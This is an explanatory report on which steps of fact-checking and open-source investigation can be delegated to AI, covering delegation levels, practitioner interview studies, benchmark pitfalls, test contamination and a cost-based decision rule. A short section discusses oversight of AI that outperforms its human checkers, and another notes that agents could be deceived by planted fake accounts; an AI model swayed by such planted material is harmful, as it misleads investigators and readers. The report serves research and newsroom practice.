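# Which verification tasks investigators can safely delegate to AI

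## How an investigation verifies a claim, and what it means to delegate a step

Verification means establishing whether a claim is true, or whether an image or document is what someone says it is. Fact-checkers verify statements by politicians and posts that spread online. People who investigate wars and human rights abuses verify videos, satellite pictures and company registers. Much of their work is called open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation that uses publicly available material.

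Both groups now hand parts of the job to AI. Often the tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, and often images, that answers in words. Sometimes it is an AI agent, a model that plans steps and uses tools such as web search over many turns without needing a new prompt each time. These tools can monitor channels, transcribe speech, suggest where a photograph comes from and draft a verdict. Whether an investigator can safely delegate has to be judged separately for each of these jobs, which is hard to do without understanding how an investigation works.

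### From a post to a published finding

Suppose a 40-second video appears on a messaging channel one morning. Smoke rises behind a row of shops, a man shouts off camera, and the caption reads "Airstrike on the market in Dorvana, today". The town and video are invented, but journalists who cover wars constantly see material like this.

Somebody first has to notice the video. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, divides discovery into searching, which starts from a research question, and monitoring, which follows a fixed set of sources over time. The desk in this example monitors 200 channels in three languages, and the video turns up on one of them. If the desk had missed it, no later step would have corrected the omission, because nobody would have known to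 look for the video.

Someone then transcribes and translates what the man shouts. A single mistranslated noun can matter. If he shouts that they have hit the depot and the translation has "market", the investigators end up with a civilian target that the witness never mentioned.

A sensible investigator looks for earlier fact-checks that already answer the claim before trying slower methods. This is called claim matching. Old footage often returns under new captions, and a fact-check from three years ago may show that the same footage was filmed in another country. A match can end the investigation in ten minutes. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because either no such fact-check exists or the search missed it.

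If the video still looks relevant, the desk saves it, because platforms remove graphic footage and users delete their own posts. OHCHR advises investigators to capture the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. They should also record a hash value, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

Then the investigators try to establish where and when someone took the image or video. Geolocation means finding the place, typically by matching visible features against maps and satellite pictures. Chronolocation means finding the time, for instance from the length of shadows. In the Dorvana video, a pharmacy and a bend in the street match one block beside the market, and the shadows fit mid-morning. Shadows can't establish the year, but a half-built apartment building in the background is better evidence of it because the building doesn't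 appear in satellite pictures until this spring.

A fake video can show a real place, so investigators also have to test authenticity. They examine the file for signs that someone generated or edited it. They read its metadata, such as the creation date, although platforms often strip or replace metadata on upload. They also trace its provenance, meaning who made it, when and where, and how it has circulated since. OHCHR recommends calling the earliest copy they find the "first copy found online", because the original may have disappeared or passed through private messages before anyone posted it.

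At this stage the desk knows, at best, that the video shows smoke beside the market in Dorvana on the right morning. To establish that an airstrike caused the smoke, it needs evidence from outside the video. This could come from footage from another angle, hospital records, an air force statement, a weapons expert who can identify a fragment, or a phone call to the pharmacy.

Finally, investigators weigh the evidence and decide what they can state. The verdict might be "an airstrike hit the market" or "an explosion occurred near the market, cause unknown." They write up the verdict, publish it with the evidence, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

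OHCHR describes an investigation as a cycle of six phases (online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis) that may repeat many times as new findings raise new questions. For fact-checks of public claims, *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) uses a shorter sequence: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict, and writing and communicating the result. A finer division is more useful to an editor considering AI, because the editor can then delegate translation without also delegating the verdict. Each step that can be separated in this way is a verification task.

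Although these steps can be separated, they still depend on one another. If the desk dates the video to the wrong year, it will request hospital records for the wrong week, find no casualties, and perhaps conclude that the strike never happened. The desk may discover some mistakes later, such as when a witness on the telephone contradicts the translation, but others go unnoticed through every remaining step and reach the reader.

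### Who does this work, and how sure they need to be

Independent fact-checking organisations are the most numerous practitioners. Warren and colleagues cite a count of 439 projects in 111 countries in May 2024. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), requires signatories to use the best available primary sources and to give enough detail for readers to repeat the work. Signatories must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They also commit to contacting whoever made the claim where possible and to correcting their mistakes openly. The code sets no threshold for how certain a fact-checker must be before calling something false.

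Visual investigation desks inside newsrooms do work closer to the Dorvana example. In an interview with the Reuters Institute, Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*, describes asking first whether an event happened, then exactly what happened and who did it. His team shows viewers the evidence as the story unfolds, partly because generative AI has given people good reason to doubt footage, and partly because openness attracts sources who know more. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the research group Forensic Architecture have similar teams, and Browne names Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, as one of his early inspirations.

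Some of this material ends up before official inquiries or courts, which have explicit standards of proof. According to OHCHR's *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, most UN commissions have adopted "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and a few, such as the 2011 commission on Libya, have used a "balance of probabilities". They do not apply the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The commission on Syria described an incident in its report if it had a reliable body of evidence, consistent with its other information, that the incident occurred. The Dorvana file might well meet that standard, but it would not be enough to convict anyone, because a prosecutor must also connect the accused to the strike.

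The standard of proof affects what AI can contribute. OHCHR requires investigators to understand the automated processes they use, and either the users or the developers must be able to explain those processes in court. If a model names a street without giving a checkable reason, the answer is a decent lead for a newsroom, but a prosecutor can do little with it until a person has matched the street by hand. Journalists have no comparable rulebook, and *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues for writing one.

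### Four levels of delegation

Delegating a step means letting AI output replace some of a person's work on it. How much it replaces depends on what checking remains, and can be divided into four levels.

- Level 1: AI suggests and a person does the work. A model proposes three towns for the video, and an investigator treats them as leads and carries out the geolocation.
- Level 2: a person checks every output. A model translates the shouting, and a speaker of the language listens to the recording with the translation in hand.
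- Level 3: a person checks a sample. A model sorts a thousand posts a day by topic, and an editor rereads fifty of them.
- Level 4: nobody checks. A model transcribes ten years of radio broadcasts so that reporters can search them.

The level depends on how a tool is used, so the same tool can have more than one. Transcripts used only as a search index may need no checking, but before a reporter quotes a sentence from one, somebody has to listen to the recording.

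Delegating a step to AI is safe if the undetected errors that result do no more expected harm than those of the human process it replaces. Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability, so a rare error that ruins someone's life can count for more than a common one that misspells a street name. Errors that a reviewer catches in time don't count in this comparison. They take up working hours, which affects whether delegation is worthwhile, but the lost time need not harm anyone outside the desk.

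Comparison with a human process can favour AI or count against it. Human monitors get tired, and four people cannot follow 200 channels properly. If they find one in ten of the relevant videos, a tool that finds half may be an improvement. The bar is much higher for verdicts, because AI would rarely be replacing one person working alone. At one Polish organisation in the interviews by Warren and colleagues, the whole team has to agree before an article appears.

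Reviewers sometimes over-rely on AI, accepting wrong output when they would have done better alone, so a level 2 procedure can look careful on paper but catch very few errors. The same error can also spread across newsrooms. Two human translators will often make different mistakes, but a dozen newsrooms using the same model may all publish the same mistranslation, and each may then take the others' stories as confirmation. Estimating expected harm one newsroom at a time leaves out this risk.

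### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An overall accuracy figure for "AI fact-checking" is not enough to determine which steps investigators can safely delegate, and reported figures vary. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation of an earlier tool in which professional journalists found that it classified 59% of claims correctly and only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report 87.7% accuracy for an AI rater at Google DeepMind that looks up evidence with a search engine.

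Some of that gap is surely progress, and models have improved again since. But the 87.7% comes from a particular task, judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given to users were accurate. The scoring counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate". A fact-checker cannot merge those categories, because printing "false" where the evidence supports only "unproven" is an error. Accuracy also varied widely. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, which implies about 92% on the rest.

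The variation is even greater across the steps of an investigation, which differ both in how often a model errs and in how much work it takes to check its output. When a model suggests a street in Dorvana, an investigator can open a satellite picture, compare the bend in the road and accept or reject the suggestion within minutes. A model could be wrong most of the time and still save a day's work. A translation is easy to check only for someone who speaks the language, and a desk with such a person might not have needed the model. If a model returns no earlier fact-check, the only real check is to search again. Checking a draft verdict means reading the evidence behind it, which is a large share of the job.

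Tasks also differ in how much harm an undetected error can do. A false alarm in monitoring wastes a minute and rarely goes undetected, because a person opens the post anyway. If monitoring misses a video, investigators may lose an important story. Identifying the wrong man in footage is much more serious, because he may face threats or arrest, and a correction will not reach everyone who saw his face. OHCHR urges special caution in identifying people and notes that it usually takes a trained forensic expert.

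A tool that is right 60% of the time may therefore be safe for suggesting locations at level 1, while a tool that is right 98% of the time may be unsafe for publishing verdicts at level 4. An editor can roughly compare ways of dividing the work by considering the error rate, the effort of checking and the harm from errors together. Practitioners already seem to reason this way. Those interviewed by Warren and colleagues worried little about mistakes in tools that flag claims, and the 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) regarded AI systems that write community notes as a support for professional fact-checking, not a substitute for it.

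### When the checker is weaker than the tool

The first three levels rely on a person who can tell good output from bad, and for some tasks it is already doubtful that people can. On the same 1,918 sentences, the human raters recruited by Jain and colleagues were right 75.1% of the time when working alone and 80.6% by majority vote, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater. The human raters came from an online pool that had not been screened for fact-checking skill. Professionals might have done better, but many organisations rely on reviewers who are no more specialised. Scalable oversight is the study of how people, often with help from AI, can supervise AI on work they cannot easily check themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors at most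 of the relevant skills. In its early experiment, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot answered difficult test questions better than either the chatbot or the same people alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to volume. A desk with four reviewers for 200 channels has to deal with both the volume of work and the difficulty of checking it. Research has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

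## What fact-checking and OSINT teams hand to AI and what they keep

In interview studies, fact-checkers mostly describe giving AI the work that surrounds a fact-check, such as monitoring, transcription, translation and background reading, and reserving the verdict for people. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), one of the widest of these studies, draws on interviews with 29 professionals from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some interviewees only typed questions into a chat tool, while others worked at organisations that had built their own systems or ran public chatbots where readers could ask about a claim. Across this range, they described the LLM as an assistant in work that people lead.

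They also reported persistent trouble with invented content (hallucination), answers that vary from one attempt to the next, sources they could not trace, and weak performance in some languages. Varying answers are a bigger problem for fact-checkers than for most office workers because readers should be able to repeat a fact-check, and they may get a different answer when they ask the same chatbot the same question.

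Four other studies rest on earlier interviews. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) covers 19 of the 21 organisations in five countries that met its criteria. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) covers the four independent fact-checking organisations in the Nordic region. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) draws on interviews with staff on six continents. Warren and colleagues asked what fact-checkers need a tool to explain at each stage of fact-checking.

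| Study | When the interviews took place | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Dierickx and colleagues | Spring 2022 and winter 2023–24 | 17 people at 4 organisations in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden |
| Wolfe and Mitra | Before May 2024 | 38 people at 29 organisations |
| Cuartielles | May to July 2024 | 20 people at 19 organisations in France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain |
| Warren and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 10 people on five continents |
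| Bozkurt and colleagues | May to September 2025 | 29 people at 28 organisations |

### The tasks they hand over

Cuartielles found that AI tools were most common in the first phase of the work, when teams gather material and monitor for false claims. Newtral, a Spanish organisation, uses a tool called ClaimHunter to pick out factual claims in politicians' posts on X, and the team then decides which ones to investigate. Newtral estimates that AI has cut the time it spends finding claims by about 72%, but that figure doesn't measure how many claims the tool misses.

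Transcription and translation are also common, and many teams use LLMs to summarise long documents or collect context before verification. Norwegian fact-checkers told Dierickx and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to help with code and draw charts from large data sets. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, describes a project that researchers presented at a conference in Dortmund. They divided the work into monitoring, research, production and distribution, and found AI in use in all four. Distribution uses included sending corrections to people who had already seen the false claim.

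Four organisations in the Mediterranean study run chatbots, on services such as WhatsApp, that match a user's question to a published fact-check. People make all the verdicts in those fact-checks, but unless someone reviews each match before it goes out, the matching runs at level 4. AI is then answering readers unchecked, and a bad match attaches a sound verdict to the wrong claim.

Fact-checkers at Check4Facts, in Greece, finish their own verification before running a machine-learning tool over the text and its sources. The tool sometimes finds a source they had missed. This arrangement is cautious because the fact-checkers have already reached a conclusion, so a bad suggestion will usually waste a few minutes. But it also saves them no work, so a short-staffed desk may not find it attractive.

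Teams differ most on whether to use AI to gather evidence. Denmark's TjekDet forbids generative AI for this, although its staff use ChatGPT to translate long emails and improve their prose. Some Norwegian fact-checkers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to find sources, and one Finnish fact-checker occasionally tried AI when other searches had failed. The people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed in 2025 mentioned evidence gathering as a use of AI, along with transcription and summarising. That may be because the tools had improved, or only because everyone interviewed already used them.

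### Language tasks and knowledge tasks

In 2024 Poynter, the American journalism institute that houses the IFCN, published advice that distinguished "language tasks" from "knowledge tasks". In a language task the model reworks material the user supplies, for instance by summarising a PDF or shortening a video. In a knowledge task, such as answering the public's questions through a chatbot, the model has to supply the facts. Under this advice, fact-checkers could use AI fairly freely for language tasks. For knowledge tasks, Rakesh Dubbudu, who runs the Indian fact-checking company Factly, advised curating the data the tool draws on.

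A Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues about asking ChatGPT many questions about Ukrainian public figures and getting wrong answers. A Polish director in the same study had customised versions of ChatGPT to extract evidence from large files, and found them useful. Wolfe and Mitra found that fact-checkers were still working out how they might use generative AI, with ideas including quality control in editing, trend analysis in investigations and teaching the public about information.

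The 2024 advice on knowledge tasks is too strict for 2026. Models can now search the web and cite the pages they find, so they no longer depend on what they learned in training. A desk that followed the advice strictly would not have tried the Google DeepMind rater described earlier, which used a search engine and was more accurate than the human raters.

The advice also understates the risk of delegating language tasks. One mistranslated noun could mislead the Dorvana investigation. Fact-checkers who worked in languages other than English told Warren and colleagues that many tools were less reliable for them, if they worked at all. A Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools did not recognize African accents. But an Argentine fact-checker was delighted with a transcription tool that Argentinians had developed.

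The reason behind the distinction still holds, though. A person can compare a model's summary of a PDF with the PDF itself, but must first find a source to check an answer the model gives from memory. Whether the output comes with material that someone on the desk can check it against is therefore a better test than whether the task is a language task. A cited answer meets this test if somebody opens the citations, as an American journalist in the same study said she would do for every source. Attaching the recording to a translation is not enough if nobody on the desk speaks the original language.

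No version of the rule helps with unpublished evidence. A Swedish fact-checker explained to Dierickx and colleagues how to get it: "I use the phone. I use people."

### The tasks they keep

Newtral and VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking service of Spain's public broadcaster, told Cuartielles that they use AI only for gathering and monitoring, and that only their professional fact-checkers decide whether something is disinformation. Written rules increasingly support this division. The project presented in Dortmund compared interviews with the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations and, according to Fengler, found no fundamental discrepancy. The guidelines emphasise human oversight and accountability, and they often prohibit automated production of content. In mid-2024 most of the Mediterranean organisations said they had received no ethical guidelines on AI from bodies such as the IFCN,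 so the rules may have followed existing practice.

Fact-checkers want more explanation from a tool when its task is closer to the verdict. Most of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed had little interest in how claim-spotting tools work. One exception, a Nigerian journalist, had noticed that a tool from the British charity Full Fact kept flagging superlatives and figures. If he is right about how it works, it would tend to miss a claim like "the minister met the arms dealer", which contains neither. When a tool gathers evidence, the fact-checkers wanted to know which terms it had searched, which sources it had checked and why each was relevant. When it gives a verdict, they also wanted to see each step of its reasoning, with the uncertainties marked.

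Several of the same people found it hard to explain how they reach a verdict, and one put it down to instinct. This makes the verdict hard to delegate, because a team that cannot describe its own reasoning will struggle to write instructions for a model or to recognise a good explanation from one. When a person relies on instinct, colleagues and editors at least review the verdict before publication. One journalist recalled redoing the fact-check about seven times as a story went through its drafts.

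Warren and colleagues found that fact-checkers look for primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data, while automated systems tend to rely on Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. In Dorvana, such a system could collect five news stories that all repeat the original caption, while a fact-checker would want the hospital's records.

Another difficulty is that some tools give their answer as a probability. Detectors of AI-generated images typically return a percentage, but Pablo Hernández of the Spanish organisation Maldita.es told Cuartielles that fact-checkers cannot call something 80% or 90% false. Six organisations in that study also found such detectors unreliable. Fengler reported the same two complaints in 2026.

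*From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study based on interviews with people from media, government and AI development in Germany and Ukraine, argues more generally that AI handles easy cases well, which would have taken a person little effort anyway, and fails on the difficult ones, where fact-checkers could use help. But help with easy cases is worth more than this suggests, because there are many of them and a few minutes saved on each adds up. The greater danger is that an editor will trust the tool with hard claims because it has done well on easy ones.

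Some tasks stay with people for reasons other than how well a model performs. *From Trust to Truth* describes fact-checkers whose organisation forbids them to put investigation material into an AI tool. A Nigerian organisation could not afford the premium features of a claim-detection tool. FactReview, in Greece, suspended work on a chatbot for lack of money. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid recognition tools so that readers could repeat the check with the same software. These decisions are not evidence of how well the models perform, and the reasons for them may not apply to a team with more money or less confidential material.

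### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are a good way to learn what teams do and why. No benchmark would have uncovered the Danish ban or the Polish preference for free tools. But interviews cannot supply error rates. An editor who hears six organisations call image detectors unreliable learns to be careful with them, but not whether the detectors wrongly flag one genuine photograph in five or one in fifty.

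These studies also provide little evidence of how common AI use is. Bozkurt and colleagues held their interviews in English and accepted only people who already used generative AI at work and whose employers had signed the IFCN code. They acknowledge that the results may overemphasise the concerns and advantages that experienced users see. In the Mediterranean study, each organisation nominated its own representative, who may know official practice better than unofficial practice. At two of those organisations, individual fact-checkers were experimenting with AI by trial and error.

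Fact-checkers can also use AI without knowing it. Many of the Nordic interviewees were unsure whether their everyday tools contained any. Denis Teyssou of the French news agency AFP told Cuartielles that the InVID plugin, which many fact-checkers use to examine videos, had included a neural network from the start, though few people knew this at the time. Watching fact-checkers work would catch some of what they leave out of interviews. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) draws on an ethnographic study, begun in 2022, of 35 fact-checkers and editors at one large European institution.

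All the interviews in the table predate the models of late 2026, most of them by more than two years. The Nordic evidence on generative AI is especially thin: six conversations of 4 to 12 minutes each, held in the winter of 2023–24. Complaints about what AI can't do go out of date fastest. *From Trust to Truth* reports that AI could identify the country in a photograph but not the right city, a finding worth retesting before a desk plans around it. Objections of principle, such as the need for a person to answer for the verdict, depend less on the model.

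### The evidence on open-source investigation

These studies recruited fact-checkers and a few investigative journalists. A human rights investigator may spend months on one incident and have to satisfy a court, so the sensible division of work with AI could be different. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence about OSINT, but it is more about AI systems than the teams that use them.

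Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had studied the collection and analysis of material far more than verification, reporting and decisions. More than twenty of the studies named invented content as a concern. Only one measured how often it appeared in an OSINT system's final output, and it reported a rate of 4%. That system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. The reviewers describe the test conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce. A desk that fetches its documents from 200 messaging channels, some of them run by propagandists, has no reason to expect the same rate.

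The evidence is smaller than the figure of 74 studies suggests. The reviewers set aside 14 studies on unrelated fields such as quantum computing and surgery. They extracted full data from 48, and the single measured rate comes from that group. They chose the studies by expert judgement, so another team might have found a measurement that they missed. Much of the relevant work deals with cyber threat intelligence, which means tracking hackers and malicious software, a very different task from working out what is burning behind a row of shops.

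The review compares results from two cybersecurity tests. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.25%, against an average of 72.24% for 30 human experts. Another group built a test from the workflow of threat analysts, who sort incoming material, search further and draft a report. None of the models in that test met the analysts' standard for describing complex attackers or for the quality of the report. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better on both tests. But an editor could still learn very little from the multiple-choice test about whether a model can do the analyst's job.

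The review found that researchers had tested OSINT agents only in benign conditions. This is a serious gap because people who post false footage are trying to deceive investigators. An agent that performs well on honest material could still be misled by fake accounts set up to confirm one another.

Palmieri and colleagues conclude in their review that, for now, LLMs should support collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. Fact-checkers divide the work in much the same way, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the division than it seems. Palmieri and colleagues recommend it largely because so few studies have measured reliability, while fact-checkers prefer it because of professional norms and, in part, bad experiences with older models. To find out whether a current model makes more harmful errors than the people it would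 replace, a desk has to test both on the same material.

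## Testing a tool before giving it a task

Newsrooms often judge an AI tool by trying it on the story at hand and seeing whether the output looks right. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 23 journalism practitioners discussed how they evaluate AI. Most of the tests they mentioned were specific to one story. An editor can learn from such a trial that a tool is hopeless, but not whether it makes one error in ten or one in a hundred. The participants also said their organisations lacked the time and staff to build test data. An investigations desk can build it most easily from cases it has already closed.

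### Deciding whether the material may leave the organisation

Confidentiality comes before accuracy because it determines which models the desk can test. Anything the desk uploads to a cloud model goes to the provider's computers, while a local model runs on a machine the desk controls. The Dorvana video is already public, so uploading it reveals little. Uploading a recorded call with the pharmacist who saw the explosion is riskier. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Time to update your newsroom AI safety policies* lists recordings and transcripts of sources among the data that may be too risky to share. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Should AI Write My Headline?*, the Associated Press urges its journalists to keep confidential material out of AI tools.

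In *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, Bradshaw (2026) suggests asking how much the model already knows about the subject, how bad disclosure would be, who else could gain access, and whether a safer method exists. Prior knowledge matters because the provider may train a model on the material. If the material is a leaked memo about Microsoft's hiring, it adds little to what is already written about Microsoft. If it is a list of victims' names, the model may know almost nothing else about those people and is more likely to identify them as victims.

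Bradshaw knows of no publicly documented case in which a chatbot revealed one user's document to another user. But free accounts with the main chatbots allow training on conversations by default, while business accounts tend not to. Anthropic may train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Uploading footage of killings could plausibly trigger such a flag.

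Legal demands may be a bigger risk than leaks. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the Howard Center's *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, the media lawyer David Bodney warns that a reporter's prompts can become evidence of bias or malice in a defamation case. He recommends a consistent retention policy, because deleting prompts just after a threatening letter arrives looks terrible in court. The policy should also cover logs from testing the tool.

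If the material is too sensitive for the cloud, the desk can remove identifying details, describe a document instead of uploading it, or use a local model. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, ran three small models on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The models searched collections of documents and wrote reports with citations, typically in two to three hours, and nearly all the citations pointed to real passages. But one model could not process the larger collection. A desk that has to work locally should test the model it will use, because a good result from a cloud model doesn't show that a smaller one can do the same task.

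### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Reading a published score is quicker than running a test, but the score may have little to do with the desk's work.

The cybersecurity comparison in the review by Palmieri and colleagues is a good example, but its two multiple-choice scores, 91.25% for GPT-4o and an average of 72.24% for humans, come from different sets of questions in *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 91.25% on 2,000 questions. The human average comes from 19 people with security experience who answered 80 questions from memory. GPT-4o scored 96.25% on those 80 questions, and that is the score to compare with the human average.

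So the model's lead was even larger than the review suggests, but it was in recalling facts. Two volunteers with no security experience outscored most of the experts, but Tihanyi and colleagues disqualified them after finding that they had used GPT-3.5. The 80 questions also no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. On them, *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports 95.0% for GPT-3.5 turbo and 97.5% for GPT-5, a difference of two questions. Both models scored below 70% on questions about an industrial security standard.

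*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the more realistic test in that comparison, based on analysts' daily work at a large technology company. One task was to match an attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques. Only 28% of the techniques GPT-4o named were right, and it found 23% of those the analysts had listed. None of the other three models exceeded 35% on the first measure or 19% on the second.

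The models' profiles of attackers were also thin. Their explanations of how an attack had happened were much better, with OpenAI's o3-mini averaging above 4.4 out of 5 on every criterion. The reviewers' conclusion that no model met the analysts' standard is therefore more accurate for the harder parts of the work than for the work as a whole.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025. The other two models were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with extra training on security data. These scores are too old to plan a 2026 workflow around, but the comparison is still useful because GPT-4o looked like an expert on one security test and failed badly on part of another.

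### Building the test set

For each task, the desk collects closed cases as they first arrived, with the answer the team eventually reached. It should include cases closed without an answer. Otherwise the test will be easier than the real work and won't show whether a model names a street even for a video that nobody could place. Someone who did not work on the cases should also do some of them by hand under time pressure, to give the desk a human error rate for comparison.

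The model must not have seen the test's answers. A published fact-check may be in its training data, which researchers call contamination. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a test built from Swedish journalism. The researchers removed the test articles from the data they used to train their own models. A desk using a commercial model cannot do that, so it could test the model only on claims published after its training ended.

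Testing a tool on recent claims does not fully prevent it from answering from memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write fact-checks from memory. Depending on the model, the text for 17% to 29% of the claims was close enough to the human fact-checkers' evidence to count as potentially contaminated. (The model at 29%, Qwen3.5, has no published training cut-off and may have seen some of the claims.) A recent claim can be about an old event. One from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, but the cancellation, in Scarborough, had been in the news in 2022.

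When the same models checked the claims with web search, all six did better on the contaminated ones. The largest gap was 11.34 points on macro-F1, a score that gives each type of verdict equal weight. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash first on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 first on the rest. Old claims come back in real work, so the desk can keep familiar cases, but it should score them separately.

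A model can also find the answer during the test. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) compared verdicts based only on evidence available when a claim appeared with verdicts based on all the evidence in a standard test set. Accuracy was 78.2% with the restricted evidence and 84.4% with all of it. The paper attributes 3.1 points of the difference to hindsight. The rest reflects the smaller amount of evidence that could be dated reliably.

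An AI agent with live search may find the answer even more easily, in the desk's own published article. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with medical exam questions, which an agent can look up on study sites. The desk can avoid this by testing on unpublished cases. For published ones, it can switch off live search and supply the web pages it saved during the investigation. If the desk plans to use live search, the best test is to run the tool alongside its investigators on new cases, before anyone knows the answers.

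### What to measure

For a monitoring tool, the desk measures recall, the share of relevant posts that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, or how common relevant posts are.

Suppose the desk's 200 channels produce 10,000 posts, of which 1% are relevant. A tool with a recall of 90% finds 90 of the 100 relevant posts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 irrelevant posts, it adds 495 false flags. Investigators then receive 585 flags, of which only 90 are right, a precision of about 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant posts, the same tool would have a precision of about 95%. The desk therefore needs to keep the real proportions in its test or recalculate the precision for them.

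A precision of 15% may be acceptable here, since reading 585 posts is much less work than reading 10,000. GPT-4o showed a milder version of this pattern when Chen and colleagues had it sort articles based on short descriptions. It accepted 99% of the articles the analysts wanted, but only 36% of those it accepted were wanted. The ten relevant posts that the monitoring tool missed are a bigger worry, because nobody will find them without reading a random sample of what the tool rejected.

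The desk should also count how often the tool gives no verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which tested five older models on 61,514 claims, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% can only refer to the claims it answered, so it gave a correct verdict on roughly four in ten overall. The tool could still be useful if people checked the unanswered claims, but the desk would have to budget for their time.

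Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, the desk groups answers by stated confidence and calculates what share of each group is correct. Google DeepMind's researchers used their AI rater's confidence to choose what to check. The desk can't do that if only 60% of the answers its tool gives with 90% confidence are right.

All these measurements need separate results for each language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that answers GPT-4o worded with strong confidence were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for estimating a model's confidence were weak at separating true statements from false ones in languages with little training text. Good calibration doesn't make up for this weakness. If half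 the claims are true, a tool that gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an investigator tell which ones are true.

How much a tool invents can also depend on the subject of the documents. Hagar and colleagues scored invented content on an index that weighted serious inventions more heavily. One local model, GPT-OSS 20B, averaged 1.5 per report on documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Scotland and 22.5 on documents about the environmental impact of AI, so a combined average would misrepresent its performance on both. The second subject was probably common in its training data, and the model kept adding facts and documents that it had not found in the collection.

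### The decision rule

With these measurements, the desk can compare the cost of delegating a task with the cost of leaving it to a person. Let h be the minutes a person needs for one item and q the person's error rate. Let r be the minutes needed to review the AI output, p the AI error rate and d the share of AI errors that the review catches. L is the loss from one undetected error, also in minutes. The desk should delegate when

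r + p(1 − d)L < h + qL.

The left side is the review time plus the expected loss from AI errors that the reviewer misses. The right side is the same sum for a person working alone.

In an invented example, h = 60 minutes, q = 2%, r = 10 minutes and p = 10%, so the AI errs five times as often as the person. If review catches 90% of the AI's errors, only 1% of items end up with an undetected error, and delegation is better however large L is. If review catches half, 5% of items end up with an undetected error, and delegation is better only when L is below about 1,667 minutes, or about 28 hours. The desk can ask whether it would spend 28 hours of work to prevent one such mistake. It wouldn't for a misspelt street name, but it should to avoid accusing the wrong man.

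Ease of checking can matter more than a tool's accuracy. If a tool is wrong on 20% of items and investigators catch 90% of its errors, 2% of items remain wrong. If another tool is wrong on only 5% of items but investigators catch half of its errors, 2.5% remain wrong.

The rule doesn't count redoing work when a reviewer finds an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts it in a similar model, and *GDPval* (2025), a study of AI on professional tasks, found that the benefit of using AI shrinks after accounting for review and rework. In the example with 90% detection, redoing work adds 5.4 minutes per item and doesn't change the decision. If the tool were wrong half the time, redoing work would add 27 minutes per item.

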